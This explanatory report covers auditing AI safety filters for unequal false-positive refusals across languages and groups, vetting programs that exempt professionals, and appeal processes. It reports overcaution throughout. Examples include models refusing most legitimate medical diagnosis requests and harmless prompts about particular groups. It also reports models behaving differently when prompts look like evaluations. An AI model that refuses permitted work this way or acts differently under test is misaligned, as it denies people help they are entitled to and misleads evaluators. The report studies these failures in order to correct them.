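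Somali speakers faced the opposite problem. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open-weight models refused 83% to 100% of 100 prompts in English, but 5% to 60% in Somali. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of those refusals involved race and ethnicity. English speakers got the worse service in that test, perhaps because OpenAI had done most of its safety training in English.

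*AfriGuard* (2026) found that specialized safety classifiers did worse in African languages than general-purpose models, both blocking too much and missing harm. It also warns that a model's weak grasp of a language can make it look safer than it is. If a model answers a request for a forged receipt with nonsense, the answer is harmless, but the model has not recognized the fraud. Fluent speakers should therefore check the translations and read a sample of the answers.

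### Find which layer blocked

The auditor has to know which layer of a filter caused an unequal block, because each layer needs a different repair. For every request, the auditor should save the text, the stop reason the software returned, the name of the model that answered and any label identifying a classifier.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, kept most of these records when they sent Fable 5 about 6,800 questions through the API. The model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the test. All 1,945 refusals were labelled as coming from Fable 5, so none had fallen back to Opus. This surprised the researchers, but API users get a fallback only if they set one up. On one test, 266 of the 305 refusals contained no text, which suggests that they were blocked before the model began to answer.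 The other 39 contained substantial medical reasoning, which is consistent with an output classifier stopping the answer partway through.

On a rare-disease test, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests for a list of likely diagnoses, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues then sent the refused cases again in plainer words, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It refused 622 of 624 cases from a collection made up largely of inherited metabolic diseases in children, but only 40 of 82 from another, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes its refusal rates by collection to the original wording, but the refusals add up to the 1,011 from the second run. A pediatrician could get less help than a rheumatologist, even when both ask for a diagnosis. The test didn't vary who was asking, so it can't show whether Fable 5 treats users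 unequally based on who they are.

An operator's own tests may not cover the whole filter. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects using Claude Mythos 5.1, which lacks some of the safeguards on the public Fable 5.1. The model rarely refused these requests, but that result reflects its training and doesn't measure how often the full public filter blocks them.

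An auditor can separate some layers by sending the same pairs through the consumer app and the API, since the app adds a system prompt. The auditor should randomize the order of the requests. If the operator flags the auditor's account halfway through, later requests may be treated more strictly, and with a fixed order the stricter treatment would all fall on one group.

### Calculate how many prompts to send

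The number of prompts depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. If the groups receive different, unpaired prompts and the false positive rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test will wrongly report a gap in one audit out of 20 when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. To distinguish 3% from 2%, the auditor needs

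7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

legitimate prompts per group. With only 500 per group, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% only if the other group's rate was above 5%. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore publish the smallest one the test could reliably have found.

Pairing usually reduces the number. Some questions are more likely to trigger the filter whoever asks them, and this variation obscures the effect of the names when each group gets different questions. In a paired test, each question is compared with itself, and only the pairs in which the filter blocks one version and allows the other count as evidence. McNemar's test checks whether these pairs lean toward one group. If *s* is their share of all pairs and *d* is the gap in false positive rates, the auditor needs roughly

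*n* = 7.84 × *s* / *d*² pairs.

Suppose Larkfield's filter blocks both versions of 1.8% of the questions, only the Nigerian version of 1.2%, and only the British version of 0.2%. The false positive rates are again 3% and 2%, but *s* is 1.4%, so about 1,100 pairs are enough, which takes 2,200 requests instead of 7,600. If the two versions' results were unrelated, *s* would be nearly 4.9% and pairing would save no requests.

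Very low rates remain hard to compare. An auditor would need about 157,000 unpaired prompts per group to distinguish a rate of 0.075% from one of 0.05%. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 medical questions in nine languages (0.06%), far too few refusals to rank the languages. Auditors can find gaps more easily by choosing legitimate prompts close to the filter's boundary. Li and colleagues, for example, kept only requests that GPT-3.5 sometimes refused. But the resulting rates will be much higher than in ordinary traffic.

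Models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should send each version of a prompt several times. These repeats can't replace new prompts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that once Llama 3.1 8B had refused a prompt about a particular tweet, it was more likely to refuse it again. If five runs of 1,000 prompts always agree, they contain no more information than one run. The auditor should average the runs for each prompt and compare the averages in a paired test. The auditor can also send identical copies of a prompt as if they were a pair, to measure how often results differ by chance.

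Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To limit this risk, the Holm correction sorts the results from the smallest *p*-value, the one least compatible with chance, to the largest. The first must be below 0.05/20, the second below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. All 20 gaps on harmless prompts between English and the Indian languages remained significant after this correction.

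### Check how you scored the answers

Errors by an automated judge can make blocking look unequal when it isn't, or hide a real gap. The simplest judges look for phrases such as "I can't". In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026), this method flagged 7,532 of 28,000 answers as refusals, including one wrongly flagged for the words "I can't believe". A closer check put the number of real refusals at about 138.

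In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) nearly missed a disparity because their original search for refusals didn't recognize curly apostrophes. They asked three open-weight models what to do in situations such as housing assistance involving a person with a mental health condition, and varied whether that person was American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original search missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans, and without them the ratio was only 1.15.

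Many bias tests would have missed the gap because they discard refusals before scoring the remaining text. When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back, most of the seven scoring tools either treated the refusals as unbiased or flagged nearly everything. Several tools then scored the group that Llama refused more often as better treated. An auditor should count refusals separately and add a category for partial refusals, such as answers that begin with a lecture.

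Language models judge refusals more reliably than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different companies. The two judges' refusal rates for the tested models had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-answer rates had a correlation of only 0.36. Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful-answer rate of 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other, a difference larger than most of the gaps between groups. People who don't know which group each answer concerns should check a sample of the judgments, especially those used to calculate the miss rate.

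Counting fallbacks as answers can also hide a gap between groups. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included Opus's answers in Fable 5's score. Doing the same in an audit would hide that a filter sent one group to the weaker model more often.

The filter may also change during the test. If Larkfield sent all the British versions in June and all the Nigerian ones in August, retraining the classifier between those months could produce the whole gap. The auditor should send both versions close together and repeat a fixed set of prompts every day to catch unannounced changes. Even a careful audit can soon become outdated. Okonkwo and colleagues published in July 2026, and Anthropic narrowed its biology filter the next month.

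Finally, a model may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reports that explicit signs of an evaluation roughly doubled the odds of refusing harmless prompts in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, compared with signs of real use, but had no detectable effect in English. A test full of such signs could therefore exaggerate the language gap that real users experience.

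### Decide which inequality to repair

A filter meant to protect a group from hostile requests can also block the group's own members. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

Suppose a filter misses 2% of hostile prompts about Jews and 10% of those about the French, but blocks 8% of harmless prompts about Jews and 2% of those about the French. The filter protects Jews better from abuse but blocks them more often when they write about their own lives. The operator could raise the threshold for prompts that mention Jews until the filter blocked only 2% of the harmless ones, but it might then miss 12% of the hostile ones. Lowering the threshold for prompts about the French would catch more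 of the hostile ones but also block more of the harmless ones.

A better classifier could block fewer harmless messages and also miss less abuse. The operator could train it on more harmless first-person messages from each group, together with hostile messages that use the same words, so that it learns to rely less on the group's name. The operator should then repeat the audit with both harmless and hostile prompts, because a filter that let all the abuse through would pass a test that used only harmless ones.

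## Deciding who is exempt from the filter

A hospital's security team might ask for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to prove that the flaw is urgent. A thief might send the same request, and even an excellent classifier can't tell the two apart by their words. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic says that bad actors disguise dangerous biology requests as ordinary research.

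Operators therefore also consider who is asking, and under a trusted access program they loosen the filter for users they have vetted. This creates a second set of rules that outsiders can't easily see. If Larkfield lets licensed accountants ask about offshore trusts and blocks everyone else, its policy includes the test for who gets approved. An auditor who sends paired prompts from an ordinary account won't learn how that test works. A preparation firm that can't change the public rule may still get itself onto the approved list, or keep a competitor off it.

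### Meta's protected accounts

Meta's cross-check program gave selected accounts extra human review before the company removed their posts. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed documents showing that it covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the documents in September 2021, Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, is the fullest account of the program.

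When a listed account posted something that appeared to break the rules, the post stayed up while a regional team checked it. If that team found a violation, a second team reviewed the post and could apply exceptions, such as one for newsworthy posts. Hard cases could go to senior executives. A post could go through five reviews, and a single finding in the user's favor ended the process. Of the roughly 100 million enforcement attempts Meta made each day, only about 0.01%, or 10,000, reached reviewers who could apply the exceptions. Yet Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone.

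The reviews took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One took 222 days. Most views of a post come soon after it appears, so a late removal prevents little harm. The footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and people viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta would normally have disabled his account as well, but it did not. It later announced a deal for him to stream games on Facebook.

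Meta told the Board that cross-check protected people such as journalists in war zones, but it had no system for deciding which journalists to include. It had a team to enroll government officials, and businesses could qualify based on how much they spent or earned on its platforms. Meta gave the highest priority to mistakes that might reach the chief executive. The United States and Canada, Meta's most lucrative markets per user, had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts reviewed through the list. The Board concluded that business concerns had shaped the program more than human rights had.

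Cross-check prevented mistakes. At different times over about a year, reviewers found that between 30% and 90% of the listed accounts' flagged posts had broken no rule. But ordinary users needed the same protection. Meta had added a second queue for any user's posts that an algorithm identified as possibly flagged by mistake, and reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they reached. Meta removed the posts they didn't reach in time without this review. If those posts were as likely to be innocent as the reviewed ones, 70% to 80% of these removals were wrong. The true share may be lower, since reviewers took the highest-priority posts first.

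Meta refused to show the Board the list. Almost five months after the first request, it supplied a version that left out the names and gave no country, language or category for a quarter of the Instagram accounts.

Meta promised to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, said it would study one, and refused five. It agreed to clear the backlog and to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons "wherever possible". It refused, among other things, to mark protected accounts publicly, report how many views rule-breaking posts gained during the delay, or let users apply to join. Meta feared that bad actors would exploit an application process.

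### Who can get a looser AI filter

AI companies take applications, so someone they have overlooked can at least ask for an exemption. Anthropic's program for security professionals has had three tiers since October 2026. The table shows the terms as of early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Main proof | Target for a decision |
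|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations, and individuals with a paid plan | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organizations, a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | A professional record, such as certified testers or credited discoveries | Two weeks, but currently longer |
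| Specialized Access | Attacking critical systems, such as power grids, to test them | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks | None |

All three tiers include the restricted Mythos models. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity filter, and some requests stay blocked for everyone. In a September approval email, Anthropic (2026) named ransomware development as one of them and gave approved users a form for reporting mistaken blocks.

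Anthropic makes the decisions, but it reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Its terms describe no appeal process. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document but not someone whose evidence Anthropic misjudged. The company can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

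OpenAI's equivalent started in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, the company added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. As of June, the terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* allow both individuals and organizations to apply, though they may have to describe their security work and supply identity documents or other evidence of trustworthiness. OpenAI decides whom to approve, and it considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion vague enough to justify almost any decision. The terms describe no appeal, but approved users can report mistaken blocks to customer support.

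OpenAI has since added more tiers. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that the program now had a Blue and a Red level. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a few approved customers. Even organizations with Red access need further approval to use it, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

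The US government has also chosen who gets access. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default, and it released the model more widely in July.

Biologists have had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic promised researchers a way around Fable 5's biology filter. The software consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) described the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only in September, but by November researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization, and a research purpose consistent with that organization's mission for its own biology program.

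### Who is likely to be left out

The clearest evidence of unequal access concerns nationality. After the government's bar on foreign nationals, some American organizations regained Mythos 5 first, and in July DIGIT reported that Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it to international partners. The government's restrictions caused that gap, but Anthropic's own criteria could produce others. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and that it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

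These are real risks, since a government might force a local company to share its account. But the page named no countries, so applicants couldn't tell whether theirs counted against them. By early December, Anthropic had added much more detail to the page about the proof it wants but removed these factors, so applicants now can't see what might disqualify them.

The written rules also exclude independent researchers from Anthropic's two higher tiers. A freelancer who tests clients' defenses can get Defense Access as an individual, but needs to apply as an organization to write exploits. Even Defense Access requires separate approval for client work.

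Small firms can apply for Red Team Access, but some will struggle to qualify. A firm without an accreditation or a credited discovery needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm with one certified tester would not meet these requirements, however skilled its staff, though it could still qualify by finding a software flaw and getting public credit for it. OpenAI's contract also creates a risk that a bank could bear more easily than a two-person consultancy. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the program's terms, the customer must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on liability.

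People without an institutional affiliation have the most difficulty getting an exemption in biology. A retired virologist or a member of a community laboratory may have a good reason to ask about toxins but no institution whose mission could match the work.

Neither company appears to have published approval rates, so it's unknown whether they treat eligible applicants equally. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's filter in the morning and approved by the company within three hours. The newsletter guessed that Anthropic favored people with public work tied to an organization, such as conference talks. That guess is based on a few early cases and predates the current tiers.

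An excluded firm can also lose business. After the security company ArmorCode joined Anthropic's program, its product chief told SecurityBrief US that its teams could now reason about attacks "with the same depth an adversary would". A competitor without access can't make that claim. Approved firms therefore have a reason to favor strict entry rules, much like the industries Stigler described, though there is no evidence that any of them has lobbied for them.

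### What vetting achieves

Suppose 1,000 people ask for similar exploits and 10 of them are criminals. A filter that judges only the text must either block all 990 honest people or help all 10 criminals. If the operator also vets the people asking, and approves 800 of the honest ones and one of the criminals, it can help most of the honest people while refusing nine of the criminals. Changing the filter's threshold couldn't achieve this, because all 1,000 requests would get about the same score.

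Vetting also gives users more to lose by misusing the model. A banned user can open another free account in minutes, but can't as easily get another passport or build another professional reputation. Approved accounts become worth stealing, though, so Anthropic requires secure logins and limits the number of users in the higher tiers. OpenAI says in its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

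Slow approval may hurt defenders more than attackers, who can use other models in the meantime. This is a good reason to decide quickly, but a weaker reason to drop vetting, unless the other models are about as capable as the filtered one.

In the example, vetting still turned away 190 honest people. If they were a random selection, the operator might accept this in order to stop nine criminals. But if nearly all of them were freelancers or lived in poorer countries, the program would be discriminating against honest people who lacked the right documents.

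### Rules for a fairer list

An operator should publish the factors that count for and against applicants, and tie each requirement to a risk. If it accepts an employer's letter as proof that someone does real security work, it should also accept a record of responsibly reported flaws. For applicants with neither, it could accept nominations from organizations it already trusts. The Oversight Board recommended such nominations for Meta's cross-check program, and Meta agreed to explore the idea.

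Deadlines matter because an applicant who waits three months has in effect been refused for three months. Anthropic's target decision times are a good start, and the company gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to that tier while it considers the rest of their request. It should also publish how long decisions actually take, since it admits that Red Team reviews are running late.

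Approval rates by type of applicant would show where to look for unfairness. Suppose Larkfield approves 360 of 400 accounting firms (90%) and 60 of 100 self-employed accountants (60%). The self-employed may have sent weaker evidence, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias. But if 30 of the 40 refused self-employed accountants lacked only a letter from an employer, that requirement explains the whole gap. Larkfield could accept a license number instead and would then approve 90% of both groups. It should also count people who abandon the form halfway, since some may have stopped at a requirement they couldn't meet.

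To test its reviewers, Larkfield could have a second group judge a sample of applications without seeing the applicant's name, country or spending. The staff who decide on applications also shouldn't see the applicant's spending or report to anyone who manages the customer's account. Meta's experience shows the risk of letting commercial importance help determine who gets protection.

Exemptions should expire, and existing members should have to meet the same standard as new applicants. Anthropic moved members of its earlier program for critical software, Project Glasswing, into Specialized Access without requiring reapproval for current models, while newcomers face an in-depth review. This avoided interrupting important security work, but a permanent arrangement would protect early members. Refused applicants also need to be told why and given a way to contest the decision.

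Finally, an operator should use applications for exemption to find mistakes in the filter. The professionals who apply are often best able to explain why a block was wrong, and once they are exempt they have less reason to complain. If 200 of 300 accountants applied because Larkfield's filter had blocked ordinary questions about deductions, and Larkfield only exempted them, other taxpayers would still face the same block. Larkfield should retrain the classifier to allow those questions from anyone.

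## Designing appeals that correct errors

To appeal a decision is to ask someone with the power to reverse it to reconsider. Before Larkfield offers appeals to taxpayers whose questions its filter has blocked, it must decide what they can contest, who rules on appeals, how quickly and on what evidence. It must also decide whether a successful appeal changes the filter or only gets that taxpayer an answer.

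### Safeguards from a film censorship case

The classic safeguards come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to get a license from a board of censors before showing a film. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without one, and the state convicted him, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The justices reversed the conviction because Maryland's procedure gave films too little protection from the censors' mistakes.

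In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court set three conditions for film censorship. The censor, not the theater, must go to court and prove that the film lacks constitutional protection. Any ban before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo. The court must also reach a final decision promptly. Maryland set no deadlines, and one distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final ruling in its favor. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), Chicago's system failed the same conditions because the city could take 50 to 57 days before going to court, and nothing guaranteed a prompt decision afterwards.

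The justices also explained why few people would appeal without these safeguards. A theater's stake in any one film might not justify a lawsuit, and a distributor could show the film in other states. A chatbot user has even less at stake in one answer and can try another assistant.

*Freedman* limits governments, so it doesn't bind Larkfield, and no court could rule on every blocked tax question. But Larkfield can copy the burden of proof by requiring its reviewer to name the rule and explain how the question broke it, so the taxpayer doesn't have to prove good intentions. Keeping the restraint brief is harder, because an operator can't release dangerous instructions provisionally and then take them back. An operator has more flexibility with accounts. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the maker of a restricted GPT, a customized version of ChatGPT, can in some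 cases keep using it privately during an appeal but can't edit or share it.

### What users can appeal

AI companies mainly offer appeals against account decisions. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* describes a form for banned users, a review request for organizations on hold, and an email address for contesting warnings. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse an enforcement action if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may" give reasons and "may reassess".

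Users have fewer options when the filter blocks an answer. In June 2026, after Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limit visible, it told users who suspected a mistake to click a thumbs-down button or run a feedback command. It offered an appeal form only for API requests, according to the statement reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Feedback can help retrain a classifier, but it isn't an appeal, because nobody has to decide the user's case or reply. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* advises users with legitimate requests to avoid patterns that trigger false positives, which leaves them to work around the company's error.

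Denied exemption requests deserve the fullest review because a single refusal can keep a security firm from doing its work for months. Yet the terms of the trusted access programs for security work include no provision for appeal.

European law may not fill these gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest decisions that restrict their content or accounts, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* acknowledges this right for "certain" moderation decisions. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the designation to bring risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers from January 2027. They don't list a right to appeal a refused answer, and they consider it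 an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself.

### Who decides

The company itself can review an appeal fastest. Article 20 of the DSA gives users a free internal complaint process, and platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions were accurate or that its reviewers were reluctant to overrule them.

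Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. Platforms pay for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but the decisions don't bind them. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

Some platforms largely ignore the results. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German settlement body where two of them work. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases about TikTok and in fewer than 7% of cases about Meta's platforms.

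Payment can also affect a reviewer's independence. Appeals Centre Europe, another settlement body, began with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the centre would then be funded by fees charged to platforms for each case. A body paid per case earns more when users bring more disputes, and users may bring more if they usually win. But when the centre's staff could examine the content, they sided with the platform 41% of the time, so they don't appear to favor users automatically.

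The Oversight Board has the opposite problem, because one company decides how much money it gets. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after an unwelcome ruling. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), a $30 million contribution secured the Board's work through 2027. In May 2026 Meta extended its funding through 2028, adding $13 million according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Yet Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut its funding significantly in 2026, signaled more cuts, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. The trust protects the Board from punishment for a single decision, but members still know that Meta will decide on the next payment.

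Meta's Oversight Board can hear only a few cases, so it works better as a source of precedents than as a remedy for most users. It also took about five years to review Meta's harshest penalty, disabling accounts. Turner (2026) describes that first review in Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the Board raised "due process concerns" about the bans in June 2026. The Board has since taken another case, announced in its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

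Larkfield could have its own staff decide most appeals, if the staff reviewing an appeal didn't make the original decision and don't report to the person who sets the threshold. It could send a few hard cases to an outside panel that several operators fund under a fixed formula, so that no single company could defund it.

### What the reviewer sees, and how soon

Outside reviewers often never see the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre's staff examined the content in 2,907 of them and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Including the default rulings would raise the overturn rate to 88%, though staff hadn't examined the content in most cases. Default rulings may also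 explain much of Maynard's finding that platforms lost 85.5% of outside disputes.

A default ruling puts the burden of proof on whoever imposed the restriction, as *Freedman v. Maryland* did. But a platform can disregard the centre's ruling, whereas a court could have forced Maryland to let the film be shown.

The centre had the most trouble with suspended accounts. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could examine the content in fewer than 150. In some cases, platforms said they couldn't find the offending post.

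An AI operator can give appeal reviewers the evidence they need by saving the request, any attached files, the rule applied, and the classifier's version and score. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, while Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case, so an operator with a similar retention limit would have to preserve the record as soon as someone appealed. For a suspension, the reviewer needs all the conversations that led to it.

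Someone with a tax return due tomorrow can't use an answer that arrives in 65 days. Larkfield could aim to automatically recheck a blocked question within seconds, have a person review it within a day if the user still objects, and decide suspensions within a week. It could also adopt a step from User Rights, which sends the user's explanation to the platform before ruling. Platforms then corrected their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases, although one platform did so in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%.

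### Whether a successful appeal changes the rule

Suppose Larkfield grants 40 appeals in March, and 30 of them concern home offices. If it only answers those 30 questions, the filter will block the next one too. Larkfield should therefore require a rule's owner to rewrite the rule or explain in writing why it should stay once it has drawn a set number of successful appeals, such as ten in a month. Staff can also add the wrongly blocked questions to the training data, then check that the retrained classifier doesn't miss more fraud.

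Appeals Centre Europe decides individual disputes and leaves general comments on policy out of its rulings, while the Oversight Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules. The Board made over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta carried out about 75% of them, according to MediaPost. These changes are probably the Board's greatest effect on ordinary users, who benefit from better rules even if they never appeal.

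### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. It depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions were wrong. Let *W* be the number of wrong decisions and *R* the number of right ones, and let *a*W and *a*R be the shares of each that people appeal. If reviewers reverse a share *s* of the wrong decisions they see and none of the right ones, the overturn rate is

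*s* × *a*W × *W* / (*a*W × *W* + *a*R × *R*),

while the error rate is *W*/(*W* + *R*).

Suppose Larkfield suspends 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly suspended users, 200 appeal and 160 win. The overturn rate is then 13% (160 of 1,190) if 1% of the rightly suspended users appeal, but 0.8% (160 of 20,000) if 20% of them do, even though Larkfield's error rate is 1% in both cases.

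In *Freedman*, the justices could list only three reported cases, and Maryland's highest court had reversed the state's censorship board in all of them. Those reversals are a good reason to distrust the board, but they don't show how many of its other decisions were wrong.

Anthropic publishes the numbers needed to calculate an overturn rate for account bans. The 2024 figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For the second half of 2025, the number of bans comes from the January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and the appeal figures come from the campaign site No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, which copied them from Anthropic.

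| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate tripled. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. If reviewers reversed every wrongful ban and no others, about 42,000 bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as reviewers found appealed ones to be, the total would be about 1.2 million. The published totals aren't enough to narrow that range, and they cover only bans, not blocked answers.

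OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives headline figures for government requests and child safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for suspensions or appeals. The company reports complaints about its European services in separate data files.

### How appeals can widen a gap

Suppose Larkfield's filter wrongly blocks 1,000 questions from native English speakers and 1,000 from recent immigrants. The native speakers appeal 10% of their blocks, the immigrants appeal 2%, and 80% of appeals succeed in each group.

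| Group | Wrong blocks | Appeals | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 920 |
| Recent immigrants | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 984 |

The filter treated the groups equally, but after appeals the immigrants were left with 64 more uncorrected errors than the other group. Larkfield's reviewers were fair, and an auditor who compared overturn rates would find 80% for both groups.

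The gap can grow if Larkfield retrains its classifier on successful appeals. The new training data would include 80 corrected examples in the native speakers' style and 16 in the immigrants', so the next version would probably improve more for native speakers. Predictive policing software fails in a similar way when it learns only from crimes found where officers already patrol.

People may appeal less because they don't know they can, have no time, fear drawing attention to themselves, or can't appeal in their own language. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but users must fill in the form in one of seven. Romanian isn't one of them, so a Romanian speaker has to contest the removal of a Romanian post in another language.

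### Finding errors that nobody appeals

The best remedy is to review a random sample of the blocks that nobody contested. Larkfield could draw 500 from each group and have tax experts judge them without knowing who asked. If 150 of the native speakers' blocks and 250 of the immigrants' were wrong, the estimated error rates for uncontested blocks would be 30% and 50%, each accurate to within about four percentage points. Larkfield would then know which group's questions to add to its training data. At six minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours. They would directly correct only 400 blocks, and strangers would read private tax questions from people who hadn't asked for a review.

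In automatic second review, a slower and more accurate model checks every block before the user sees it, whether or not the user would have complained. In the earlier example, a filter blocks 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. If the second model clears 60% of the legitimate requests and mistakenly clears 5% of the harmful ones, it unblocks 30,000 legitimate requests and lets through about 50 harmful ones. An operator might accept that for tax fraud but not for nerve agents. The second model may also share the first one's weaknesses. If it cleared 60% of the native speakers' wrong blocks but only 30% of the immigrants', it would leave a gap of 300 errors between the two groups, much worse than the gap of 64 that appeals produced.

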